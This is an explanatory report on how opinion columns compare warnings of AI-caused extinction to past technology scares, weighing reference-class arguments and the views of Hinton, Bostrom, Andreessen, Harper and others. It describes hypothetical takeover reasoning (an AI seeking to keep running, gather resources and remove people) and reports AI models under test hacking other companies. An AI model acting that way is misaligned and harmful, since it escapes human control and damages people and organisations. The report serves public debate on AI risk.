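# Comparisons of AI doom warnings to past technology scares in opinion columns

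## Background: AI extinction warnings and the appeal to history

Since 2023, prominent AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies have warned that artificial intelligence could one day kill everyone or take control of the world from humans. Many opinion writers have responded that people once feared the printing press, electricity, nuclear power, the first computers, the Year 2000 bug and overpopulation, and that civilisation has survived. The summary above The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) reads, "Dire predictions have accompanied every so-called dangerous advance."

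The columns usually call the danger "AI doom". The term is loose, and whether the appeal to history works depends a good deal on what the people giving the warnings claim.

### What the warnings claim

The warnings concern AI systems that do not exist yet. Those who give them expect developers to build a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, and doubt that anyone could control it. The newsletter Hyperdimensional compares this jump in capability to the one that separated humans from chimpanzees, after which other species fared badly.

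The best-known explanation of why such a system would harm people comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Mark O'Connell (2026) retells his thought experiment in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*. A stationery company instructs a superintelligent AI to make as many paper clips as it can. The AI pursues only that goal and ends up turning all available matter, including people, into paper clips or the means of making them. The harm results from an instruction that left out human welfare, not from malice. O'Connell, who spent some months among people with these worries a decade ago, was not convinced.

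Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, thinks that an AI with an ordinary goal may develop its own subgoals, which may lead it to want people gone, according to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). The usual reasoning is that a system can achieve nearly any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls more resources, and people can get in the way of both.

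The argument depends on four steps, and a critic can dispute any of them. Developers have to build the system. Alignment, the work of keeping an AI system to human intentions as it grows more capable, has to fall short. The system has to pursue something incompatible with human survival or freedom, and people have to be unable to stop it. On the last point, Hinton has said that an AI would not need a body, because it could cause chaos by talking to people, design biological and computer viruses, or mount cyberattacks.

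Some sceptics challenge particular steps in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) relies on Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND. Vermeer and his colleagues looked at three routes to extinction (nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate) and concluded that all three require human action and that anyone attempting them would face serious obstacles, though they would not rule extinction out. The appeal to history doesn't address these steps, and much of its attraction is that a columnist can make it without an opinion on how AI works.

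Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is its extreme end, the chance of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study of 89 "superforecasters", people with better than average prediction records, and other experts. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population at 2.1 per cent, and the chance of extinction by AI this century at 0.38 per cent. Some writers use the terms more loosely. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) applies "existential" to everything from loss of control to extinction.

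Warnings of extinction differ from fears about jobs, privacy or pupils handing in essays written by a chatbot. Those fears mostly concern systems already on the market, and none of them depends on a machine that outwits its makers. An essay in Prospect lists lost jobs, the theft of intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres and the industry's growing power as real and present risks. It treats these separately from extinction, which many people who work on the present harms regard as a distraction.

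Many columnists treat the fear of losing jobs to machines and the fear of extinction as one. The commentary in *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, passes from English workers who attacked machines straight to the fear that AI will "awaken" and take over the world. Its commentator credits the economist John Maynard Keynes with seeing in 1930 that automation creates more jobs than it destroys. Even if that is right, it is evidence about employment and has no bearing on whether engineers could control a machine smarter than they are. James Lewis's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, also for CSIS, argues that the real problems are how to share new wealth and leisure and how to help people move from old jobs to new ones, and that talk of apocalypse doesn't help. That claim about priorities needs an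 argument that the extinction risk is small.

### Spring 2023: two open letters

Most of the columns followed one of two bursts of news. The first came in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, collected more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded.

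The letter itself combines fears of machines flooding the world with propaganda, automating away all the jobs, and escaping our control of civilisation, so columnists who blur the three have some excuse.

The second document was much narrower. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a single sentence, quoted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton and Bengio, as well as the people who wrote the standard textbook on AI and the chief executives of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. According to an introductory note to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the statement was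 brief because experts and the public were already discussing a broad spectrum of AI risks, and the organisers wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe. Its brevity meant that it gave no probability or date and did not explain how extinction would come about.

Replies appeared within days. In *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, published in the online magazine spiked, Norman Lewis (2023) complained that a topic once confined to a few computer scientists had become the subject of "near daily public debate" and a lot of doom-mongering. *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, examines the one-sentence extinction warning word by word. ITIF argues that to "mitigate" a danger is to reduce one that nobody can remove. That fits viruses and atomic bombs, whose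 horrors are real, but ITIF thinks the comparison is misleading because many AI risks are vague and speculative and others seem manageable.

Those warning about AI also appealed to history, but they chose different cases from the sceptics. The press release accompanying the statement compares concern about AI to early discussions of atomic energy. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed, and that pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19. The Future of Life Institute's letter has a footnote on human cloning and other technologies that society had paused.

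### September 2026: a resignation and a number

Resignations had already set off one round of columns in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic, left with a public letter warning that the world was in peril, and around the same time Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. A RealClearWorld opinion piece (2026) treats both departures as part of a single panic, though Hitzig was worried about users being manipulated.

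Events over the summer then made people more nervous. In July, an AI model that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own AI tools had also carried out hacks. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, from CBS News, describes these hacks and a July letter in which more than 1,300 AI company staff asked the US government to support an international effort to pace the most advanced AI development.

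On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "Self-improving" refers to AI that helps to build more capable AI, perhaps faster than people can supervise. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

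Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him the next day. Hubinger's own estimate of the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade was more than 10 per cent, and he said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The same day, Hinton said on the BBC's Newsnight that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, but that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He also said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1 per cent, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*.

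Coverage tended to leave out two qualifications as the story spread. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* makes clear that the figure was Hubinger's own, not his employer's, and that he called the risk from existing models low. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes a CNN interview in which Coxon also said that there was no risk of extinction "right now" because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale.

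The number also changed as it was repeated. O'Connell attributes the 10 per cent to Coxon, but Coxon's post contained no percentage. The pension column in The Irish Times gives the figure as more than 10 per cent by 2030, which combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, although Hubinger's forecast runs to 2036. Anyone who wants to add AI to a list of failed prophecies has to know what was predicted and by when. A reader of the pension column might count the prediction as failed in 2031, with five years of Hubinger's forecast still to run.

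The warnings have continued since. On 20 November, Hinton told Siobhan Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that companies were creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind.

### Reference classes and the outside view

Forecasters have terms for the kind of reasoning the columnists use, though the columnists rarely use those terms. Suppose a town council is adding a wing to a school and the builder promises to finish in twelve months. The council could judge the promise by studying the plans, the suppliers and the size of the crew, or it could ignore all that and look up how long the last ten wings it paid for took. If eight of the ten ran late, and a typical one took seventeen months, a sensible treasurer will budget for about seventeen months, however good the plans look.

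The ten earlier jobs are the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison with a new one. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class, and here eight of the ten jobs finished late. Forecasting from the record of similar cases instead of the details of the case at hand is called taking the outside view. It is a good corrective because builders usually have a reason to think the next job will be different. It works badly when the next job really is different. If the eleventh project is a railway tunnel, the record of ten school wings is a poor guide to whether it will finish late.

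The columnists argue that people have repeatedly predicted that new technologies would bring ruin, and that the ruin has not come. They regard the AI forecasts as part of the same series and conclude that these will probably fail too.

The plainest version of the appeal to history is in TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, where the columnist runs through grey goo (imaginary self-copying nanomachines that eat the living world), "Frankenfoods" and killer robots, and predicts that in thirty years somebody will be writing about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s. But the columnist concedes that it is new for the loudest alarms to come from the people building the technology rather than from outside moralists. Palladium's magazine essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) is more careful. The essayist lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming ahead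 of AI, and asks why so many people are always convinced that technology is about to destroy civilisation, but also grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate apart from the trend. A reader who accepts this can let the record of past predictions lower their initial estimate of the risk from AI, but still has to evaluate the specific case for it.

### What counts as a column

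This report uses "column" loosely to mean signed opinion in newspapers and magazines, editorials, think-tank commentary and regular newsletters. The term excludes news reports, such as those of Coxon's resignation or Hinton's interview.

Labels such as "commentary" matter because they show readers who is speaking and on whose behalf. Vijay Pande (2023) predicted that in thirty years people would not wish AI away, just as they don't now wish away electricity or cars. Fortune ran the piece as commentary and noted that the views were the author's alone. Pande is a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. James Lewis compared AI with Gutenberg's press in *Waiting for Skynet*, which CSIS also labels as commentary.

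The company heads who signed the 2023 statement also have an interest at stake, since they sell the product they warned about. In September 2026, a leaked copy of Anthropic's share prospectus contained a warning of "existential risks to humanity". The Los Angeles Times columnist suggested three possible reasons for it, including "doom-bragging", or advertising a product by how dangerous it is. Coxon's warning is harder to explain that way, because he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested.

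## What the columns say

Most columnists who bring history into the AI debate list things that people once feared and point out that humanity survived. Others treat the alarm as a symptom and use history to explain why people are afraid. A smaller number review the same history and admit that it no longer reassures them. Many writers combine the first two approaches, often within a few paragraphs.

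### "We are still here"

McGarry's *In a Word ... Doom*, published in The Irish Times in April 2026, is almost entirely a list of technology scares. It describes an RTÉ radio programme that replayed a 1952 debate about radio, the car and the gramophone, in which one panellist called all three "damnable" and another thought radio had "reduced people to a moronic state". McGarry adds that Éamon de Valera, opening Ireland's television service as president in 1961, admitted that the power of the new medium sometimes made him "somewhat afraid". AI is the latest scare on the list, and McGarry has "every confidence we will survive" it.

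Only one of those speakers spoke of extinction. Seán MacBride, a former minister for external affairs, said that the speed of news was a potent cause of war, which would "probably ensure the destruction of the human race in the end". He feared that radio made war more likely, and he set no date, so the 74 years since have not proved him wrong. The other panellists thought that the new machines made people stupid or hurried, and plenty of people would still agree. Humanity survived the car, though cars have killed a great many motorists and pedestrians.

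Lewis makes the same argument for a policy audience. He calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says all of them proved wrong. His evidence includes a 1964 New Republic article announcing an age of famine, warnings from the early 1970s that the planet could not sustain 4 billion people, and a pundit's forecast in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time. The last example fits poorly, because a pandemic arrived within a year or so of the forecast and, by Lewis's own count, killed 7 million people in three years. The pundit's number was too high by that count, but a government that had stockpiled masks because of the warning would have benefited. Lewis also leaves the fear of nuclear weapons out of his series of groundless panics, since he considers them the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe.

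The columnist at TechCentral.ie offers a better precedent in grey goo, the self-copying machines that nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler described in two paragraphs of a 1986 book. Like the warnings about superintelligence, his came from someone in the field and described how a technology that nobody had yet built could end all human life. The Royal Society examined the scenario and judged it too remote to concern regulators, a Cambridge professor rated it about as viable as time travel, and by 2004 Drexler wished he had never coined the term. People stopped worrying about grey goo because specialists had examined the mechanism and found it far-fetched, not because they had lived alongside self-copying machines without harm. Specialists have also examined the case for AI risk, but they disagree, and some of the most eminent are among those raising the alarm.

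The same columnist counts Alan Turing among the scaremongers because he told BBC listeners that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and answers that we're still here. But Turing was talking about thinking machines that nobody has built, so our survival would refute him only if he had predicted that we would be gone by now. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* describes a similar mistake over a 2018 retweet by the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. Her critics read it as giving humanity until 2023 to solve the problem, and when 2023 came they pointed out that everyone was still alive. But even on their reading, the retweet set a deadline for action and didn't predict that everyone would be dead by then.

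Many of these writers assume that people have always predicted the end of the world. McGarry thinks each generation passes the idea to the next. Torres (2026), who has written a history of thought about human extinction, disagrees in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, arguing that for nearly all of Western history almost everyone believed humanity was indestructible. The essayist in Palladium finds no popular fear in either industrial revolution that technology would end civilisation, though intellectuals worried that the coal would run out. The Christian movements that expected the Last Judgment were looking forward to a permanent utopia. If Torres and the Palladium essayist are right, almost nobody thought that printing, the telegraph or the bicycle would cause human extinction, and there have been far fewer failed predictions of extinction than complaints about new machines.

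Some columns that list past scares don't address extinction. The Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* lists nine, from Socrates' distrust of writing to social media, to calm fears about AI's effects on jobs and culture and about the water and electricity that data centres use. The nine come from Techlashed, an online timeline of moral panics that Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University built largely with AI. The column adds that the sewing machine created far more work than it destroyed, and that the number of bank tellers rose for decades after cash machines arrived. The comparison is fair, since the old and new fears are about the same sort of harm. One reader disagreed about the old scares, though, commenting that television, video games and the internet were still destroying families.

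A Wall Street Journal column carried by the Greek news site To Vima, written soon after OpenAI fired and rehired Sam Altman in November 2023, does address extinction. The columnist points out that humanity has so far survived the atom bomb, genetic engineering and its own pollution, and gives a reason for expecting it to survive AI. An electric switch has to work millions of times in unimportant places before anyone fits one in a nuclear power plant. The columnist expects AI to have to earn trust the same way, by recommending television programmes and predicting the side effects of drugs before anyone lets it near weapons. This is a much better argument than the list of survived threats, because it describes how engineers prevent the worst harms of a new technology. But it assumes that the testing is harmless, and the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was being tested at the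 time. A switch also stays the same throughout its trials, whereas AI companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones.

Several writers got their list of past scares from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm where Pande is a partner. On 6 June 2023 he published *AI Will Save the World*, an essay that likened the fear of AI to a "moral panic", as *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* reported in Fortune (Guzman, 2023). The full text, on the firm's site, claims that every technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet, set off such a panic, and credits the Pessimists Archive, a website of old newspaper scares. The Free Press, an American news and opinion site, also ran the essay. *We’re not all going to die*, a guest essay in South Africa's Daily Maverick, says its writer had been falling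 for pessimism and found Andreessen "refreshing and convincing". It also calls the archive's cuttings "amusing in hindsight". This makes the archive flawed as evidence, because warnings that came true aren't amusing and would be left out.

Other columnists list past scares in a single sentence. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* describes elite panic "from the printing press to television" and adds, "yet the world still turns". In 2023 a writer in The Critic observed that since the Year 2000 bug we have gone from fearing that computers are too stupid to fearing that they are too clever. The old scares on these lists often differ from the fear about AI that the writer is answering.

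| Writer or outlet | What people once feared | The fears about AI in question |
|---|---|---|
| McGarry | Radio, the car, the gramophone, television | Lost jobs, takeover and enslavement, in one sentence |
| Lewis | Famine, overpopulation, pandemics, peak oil | Extinction, then lost jobs |
| TechCentral.ie | Early computers, grey goo, genetically modified food, bicycles | Takeover; the columnist finds the worry about jobs reasonable |
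| The Dossier | Nine technologies, from writing to social media | Lost jobs, debased culture, data centres |
| To Vima (Wall Street Journal) | The atom bomb, selective breeding, genetic engineering, pollution | Extinction |
| a16z (Andreessen) | Electric lighting, the car, radio, the internet | Extinction, harm to society, lost jobs |
| The Spectator Australia | Everything from printing to television | Existential risk |
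| The Critic | The Year 2000 bug, Covid-19, climate change | Extinction, propaganda |

The Spectator Australia's columnist compares a warning of extinction to past fears about printing and television, which few people expected to kill anyone. Lewis and the writers in The Wall Street Journal and The Critic make closer comparisons, to other fears of mass death or collapse.

### Explaining the fear

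Lewis goes straight from the list to asking why people warn of extinction. Whether they are right is not the question, he writes, "since they are not". He argues that nuclear war gave popular culture a template for stories about science running out of control, which film-makers have used since 1945. He also blames the attacks of 9/11, the 2008 financial crisis and lost wars in the Middle East for weakening the belief that democracies can manage change. The internet, he adds, gives rumour a giant audience, and companies and commentators have found that horror stories hold attention.

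Andreessen, at a16z, explains the warnings by comparing them to Prohibition in the United States. Reform movements contain "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the cause, and "Bootleggers", who profit from the new rules. He thinks that AI companies asking for regulation want protection from competitors, and that people whose salaries depend on AI risk are "paid to be doomers". He also calls the whole movement a cult in the tradition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming upheaval after which a purified world begins. An essay for the Social Science Research Council describes the pattern more soberly: a corrupt present, a prophecy that calls people to act, then a time of tribulation. AI warnings do fit this pattern, but most warnings that ask for action fit some of it. A public health campaign, for example, tells people that things are bad, that worse is coming and that they should change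 their ways.

Andreessen's investments are as much a reason to discount his view as a salary is to discount an AI safety researcher's. He acknowledges that a moral panic doesn't mean "there is nothing to be concerned about", and that impugning people's motives is not enough. He argues that AI is mathematics and code, lacks the drive to compete that evolution gave to animals, and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". If that argument were sound, it would settle the question without any appeal to history. But a machine can pursue a goal without desires in Andreessen's sense, as a chess program does when it captures a queen. The machine in Bostrom's paper clip story needs only to be good at finding means to a goal.

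*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) offers the most detailed theory, a "Tech Panic Cycle" with four stages. It was published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose work ITIF promotes. In Trusting Beginnings, only inventors and specialists know the new tool and fear is low, though the first critics have begun to raise the alarm. In Rising Panic, politicians and threatened industries join the critics, and newspapers compete to print the most lurid version, until the alarm reaches a "height of hysteria". In Deflating Fears, the public adopts the tool and finds it useful. In Moving On, people ridicule the old fears, and the alarmists turn to the next invention.

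Grady and Castro use recorded music as an example. Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, and in 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa complained that recordings would ruin singing as an accomplishment. By the 1920s newspapers were blaming jazz for suicides and murders. The American Federation of Musicians banned its members from recording in 1942. A poll found that 73 per cent of Americans wanted legal action against the union, which gave up the ban in return for royalties, and the fear subsided. Grady and Castro describe similar fears about printed books and films. They blame these fears on elites who resent wider access, established industries that fear competition, professional critics of technology, and the press. ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”* (2023), the press release for the report, urges policymakers to hold off regulating generative AI.

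This is a convincing description of how people complain about new media, but it has several weaknesses as a guide to whether a particular warning is true. Grady and Castro took all their cases from the creative industries, where people feared corrupted morals and lost livelihoods. Their cycle has no stage at which the alarm turns out to be right. While fear is rising, a sound warning would look just like an unsound one, since newspapers would exaggerate either, and politicians and companies with a stake in the issue would repeat it. People could tell the two apart only in the later stages, which would never happen if humanity went extinct.

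The cycle also doesn't specify how long any stage lasts. Grady and Castro put generative AI in the Rising Panic stage in May 2023, and by autumn 2026, with AI in everyday use, the alarm had grown. They can reply that the panic over novels took most of a century to subside, but then nothing in the next few decades could count against the theory. Andreessen asks of the people warning about AI, "What would falsify the hypothesis?", and the question applies equally to the other side.

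One section of the report is headed "This Time Is Not Different". But Grady and Castro also concede that past fears which never came true may have been about real risks, because "society and markets often adapted to mitigate risks". Their own cases support this. The musicians got their royalties, and Grady and Castro think concerns about age ratings for films had merit. If adaptation prevented the harm, the important question about AI is whether people could adapt in time, and waiting for the panic to pass assumes that they could.

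Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst, had made a similar case in a 2013 law review article on "technopanics", his word for intense reactions to new media and technologies, especially when young people use them. He too put much of the blame on nostalgia, elitism, special interests and a press that sells bad news. The psychologist Amy Orben drew a different conclusion from the same history in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). In her account, the public grows worried about a technology and politicians pass the question to scientists. The scientists start almost from scratch, despite earlier research on radio and television, and before they have an answer the press has moved on to a newer technology. She objects that research arrives too late to show which worries are founded, which leaves open that some are.

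After Coxon's resignation, several writers compared the AI warnings to Covid. The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), published on 15 September, called for a pause on the panic instead of a pause on AI. The next day Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, warned of regulation that would benefit elites. Later that month Lind's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026), in the online magazine UnHerd, argued that existing law, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. He notes that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, the antitrust campaigner who ran the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, both lean this way. Lind sees AI as a set of tools with uses in medicine, commerce, defence and other fields, rather than as "one" AI, and thinks governments can regulate these tools sector by sector.

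Lind objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself because self-regulation has mostly succeeded in trades where the potential harm to the public is fairly minor. His objection assumes that the potential harm from AI is greater. The law that he and Khan would rely on largely works by charging companies that have already released dangerous products. The threat of charges can deter a reckless company, but nobody could prosecute one after human extinction. So whether existing law is enough depends on how large the risk is, and calling the alarm a panic doesn't show that the risk is small.

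Writers draw opposite lessons from Covid. Strom and The Patriot Post treat it as an example of overreaction. The AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer opened a widely shared warning about AI earlier in 2026 by asking readers to think back to February 2020, when there was still time to prepare. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times essay on apocalyptic thinking, includes the essayist's point that the hurried early measures slowed the virus, and that only a third of Americans had caught it when mass vaccination began. How readers take the comparison will therefore depend on their opinion of lockdowns, and people disagree about lockdowns at least as much as about AI.

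Tyler Austin Harper, who studies the history of Western fears of extinction at Bates College in Maine, uses examples much closer to the AI warnings. His New York Times essay *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (2024) describes a wave of writing about human extinction in the 1920s. In 1924 Winston Churchill wrote that mankind now had the tools to accomplish "its own extermination", and imagined a bomb the size of an orange that could destroy a township. The biologist J.B.S. Haldane had similar thoughts about the energy inside the atom. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, artificial workers wipe out humanity, and the Tokyo production alarmed a Japanese biology professor so much that he set out to build benevolent robots as a defence.

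Harper calls such episodes "elite panics", fears that powerful people spread when they are anxious about keeping their position. He says some of the fears rested on bad science and others, such as the Cold War fear of nuclear war, on real threats. He also credits people with acting on such threats. Governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, less than a year after Churchill's warning about poison gas. Churchill also predicted the atomic bomb two decades early, but the extermination he warned of has not happened so far. Harper wants governments to fund work on AI and other existential risks as urgent public priorities, nearly the opposite of what Grady and Castro recommend.

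Harper also defines an extinction panic by the conviction that humanity is beyond redemption and destined to destroy itself. Hubinger, who put the risk at more than 10 per cent, was not calling that outcome inevitable. His number may be badly wrong, but by Harper's definition a person who gives odds and asks for precautions is not panicking.

### Why the cause of a fear does not settle whether it is true

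Suppose a hypochondriac who visits his doctor every month has now found a lump. His temperament explains the visit but gives the doctor no information about the lump, so she examines it. Philosophers call judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy.

The cause of a belief can still matter to how much weight other people give it. If a man would see a doctor whether or not anything was wrong, his visit is no evidence of illness. Likewise, if people would be just as alarmed about a harmless technology, their alarm is no evidence that AI is dangerous. This greatly weakens any case that rests entirely on how many people are frightened, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. A reader who discounts the alarm completely still has to decide whether developers will build superintelligence and whether anyone could control it.

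How far to discount alarm depends on who is alarmed. The columnist at TechCentral.ie cites a 1999 paper in Science by George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who found that the volume of media coverage predicted public fear and that the underlying risk did not. That is a good reason not to learn about AI from opinion polls, but a weaker one to ignore Hinton, who helped invent the technology. Grady and Castro explain insiders' warnings by describing "Prodigal Tech Bros", executives who undergo a sort of religious awakening, turn on their former employers and set themselves up as experts on taming them. They explain outsiders' warnings as the work of professional critics with books to sell. Because these explanations cover everybody who could give a warning, they can't help anyone pick out the good ones.

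Writers on the left make the same kind of argument but blame different people. The essayist in Prospect thinks that the AI industry has exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, along with the myth of the super-smart men who build them, and that the real counter-argument is about this framing, not the probabilities. The framing does flatter the companies, but they could still be right about the danger. The essayist at The Hinternet suggests that doomerism may be a general condition of the age that attaches itself to one object after another, first climate and now AI. The essayist admits there are "tremendous disanalogies" between the two, and thinks that if doom is a rational response to anything, it is a response to war between nuclear powers. That exception means the mood of the age can attach itself to a real danger.

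Disbelief has social causes as well. The Indian Express editorial *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* describes people who have lived through nuclear weapons, floods, heat waves and melting glaciers and now find doomsday "passé". The writer remarks that AI could well destroy humanity but "just needs to get in line", and compares these people to a smoker who knows the harm and lights up anyway. The editorial uses much the same history as the sceptics to explain why people would shrug off a real danger. Finding the cause of a belief doesn't by itself refute it, since readers would then have to reject both alarm and complacency.

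### Writers who waver

*Will AI Kill Us All?*, a September 2026 column in The American Conservative, opens by recalling earlier predictions of catastrophe. At the columnist's elementary school, pupils hid under flimsy wooden desks, and teachers told them that Soviet missiles were accurate enough to hit the principal's car. In the 1980s the danger was nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block the sun and harvests would fail. Then came climate change, which, according to the columnist, was predicted twenty years ago to kill everyone within ten years, and ten years ago to do so within twenty. These predictions leave the columnist "a little skeptical" about AI, and the columnist decides to ask a chatbot how it could plausibly cause human extinction.

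The answers change the writer's mind. Some follow the usual reasoning about self-improving AI that gathers resources and control, and the writer pictures it removing people as casually as builders clear an ant hill. A less violent possibility is that people come to depend on systems they can't check, as they already do with tax software. The columnist concludes that "we have gone way past thinking there is nothing to worry about", and that a long run of failed prophecies doesn't justify casually dismissing the latest one.

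A chatbot is a poor source of independent evidence here, since it learned from text that includes many years of writing by people who fear AI. But that doesn't make its arguments any worse, and they address how an extinction might happen, which the list of past scares could not do. The columnist also fairly asks the worried scientists to be much more specific about the dangers they see, because after Covid nobody will take experts at their word. The one-sentence statement of 2023 would not have met that demand, because it gave no mechanism.

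Roger Bate's doubts come instead from Covid. In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, published by the Brownstone Institute, he recalls that people once expected railways to cause mental breakdowns and bicycles to make women infertile or insane. Societies adapted and living standards rose, and until the pandemic Bate assumed that AI would go the same way. He now asks whether modern institutions "can be trusted to manage uncertainty without amplifying it". Strom and The Patriot Post also distrust the people who managed the pandemic, but they conclude that the public should discount the new warnings. Bate notices, as the lists do not, that societies adapted to railways and electricity partly through inspectors, engineers and courts, so the record of past success is reassuring only to someone who thinks that today's equivalents are as good.

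In *No sooner have you prepared for one apocalypse than another one arrives* (Il Foglio, 2026), the columnist doesn't claim to know whether the warnings are true. After a summer of reading about climate catastrophe, and feeling as anxious as during lockdown, the writer sees "the Silicon Valley exiles" as the next instalment. A New York Times feature brings relief because it seems to expose the marketing of the apocalypse, but it then presents another version, in which fascists will exterminate everyone. The writer doubts that any of this helps people to control the climate or AI, and thinks that it feeds despair in thirteen-year-olds. This argument is about how warnings affect the people who hear them. A warning that damages teenagers could still be accurate, in which case the people giving it would need a better way to put it.

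A New York Times essayist, summarised by Antena 3, groups AI alarm with climate, Covid and many lesser scares, and expects some of these panics to prove more far-sighted than others. Most columnists go little further, but this one also checks how accurate past AI forecasts have been, which is far more relevant than past fears about technologies such as the gramophone.

Predictions about AI have a mixed record. About a decade ago Hinton warned that AI would end radiology as a profession, but the United States now has more radiologists than ever. In 2025 Amodei said that unemployment could rise to 20 per cent within a few years, yet it is at record lows. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, suggested that AI might bring economic growth of 30 per cent this decade, while the American economy is growing at under 2 per cent. Other predictions may have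 been too cautious. In 2024 forecasters did not expect AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics, before 2035. OpenAI already claims to have solved one, though mathematicians still dispute this.

Of the three disappointing forecasts, only Hinton's has had nearly enough time to be tested. The few years Amodei gave are not up, and the decade has more than three years left. Still, the essayist draws a sensible rule from the pattern. Forecasts have been good, or even too cautious, where AI works within a system of rules, as in coding and mathematics, but much too aggressive where it has to deal with bureaucracies, physical materials and politics. The essayist suspects that the same obstacles would slow a disaster. By that rule, Hinton's routes to catastrophe are not equally likely, because a cyberattack takes place almost entirely in code, while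 a virus designed by an AI would still have to be made in a laboratory and get out into the world.

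## The argument from past false alarms, premise by premise

Written out in steps, the argument that most of the columnists make runs like this:

1. Many technologies and trends drew warnings of disaster in the past.
2. Nearly all of those warnings were wrong.
3. The warning about AI is of the same kind.
4. Therefore the warning about AI is probably wrong too.

Columnists switch between a narrow and a broad version of the argument. The narrow version is about warnings of human extinction. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post for people who argue about AI safety, summarizes it as the claim that predictions of extinction have never come true, so new ones are dubious. The post calls this a valid induction but a weak one, because it merely extends a trend. The broad version covers warnings of any harm, such as failing memories, bad morals and lost jobs.

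The narrow version covers only a handful of warnings, all of them false. The broad version covers hundreds, but a good many of those were at least partly right. Neither version supports a column claiming that hundreds of warnings were all false.

The third premise needs separate examination because whether AI belongs with the earlier cases depends on what AI is. History and simple arithmetic are enough to test the other premises.

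### How many old warnings were about mass death

The essayist in Palladium dates the first popular forecast that technology would destroy civilisation to just after the First World War. Trucks and machine guns had killed on a scale that nobody alive had seen before, and people reasoned, correctly, that weapons would keep getting deadlier. In his 1930 novel *Last and First Men*, Olaf Stapledon imagined poison gas killing everyone in Europe. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, warned the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air.

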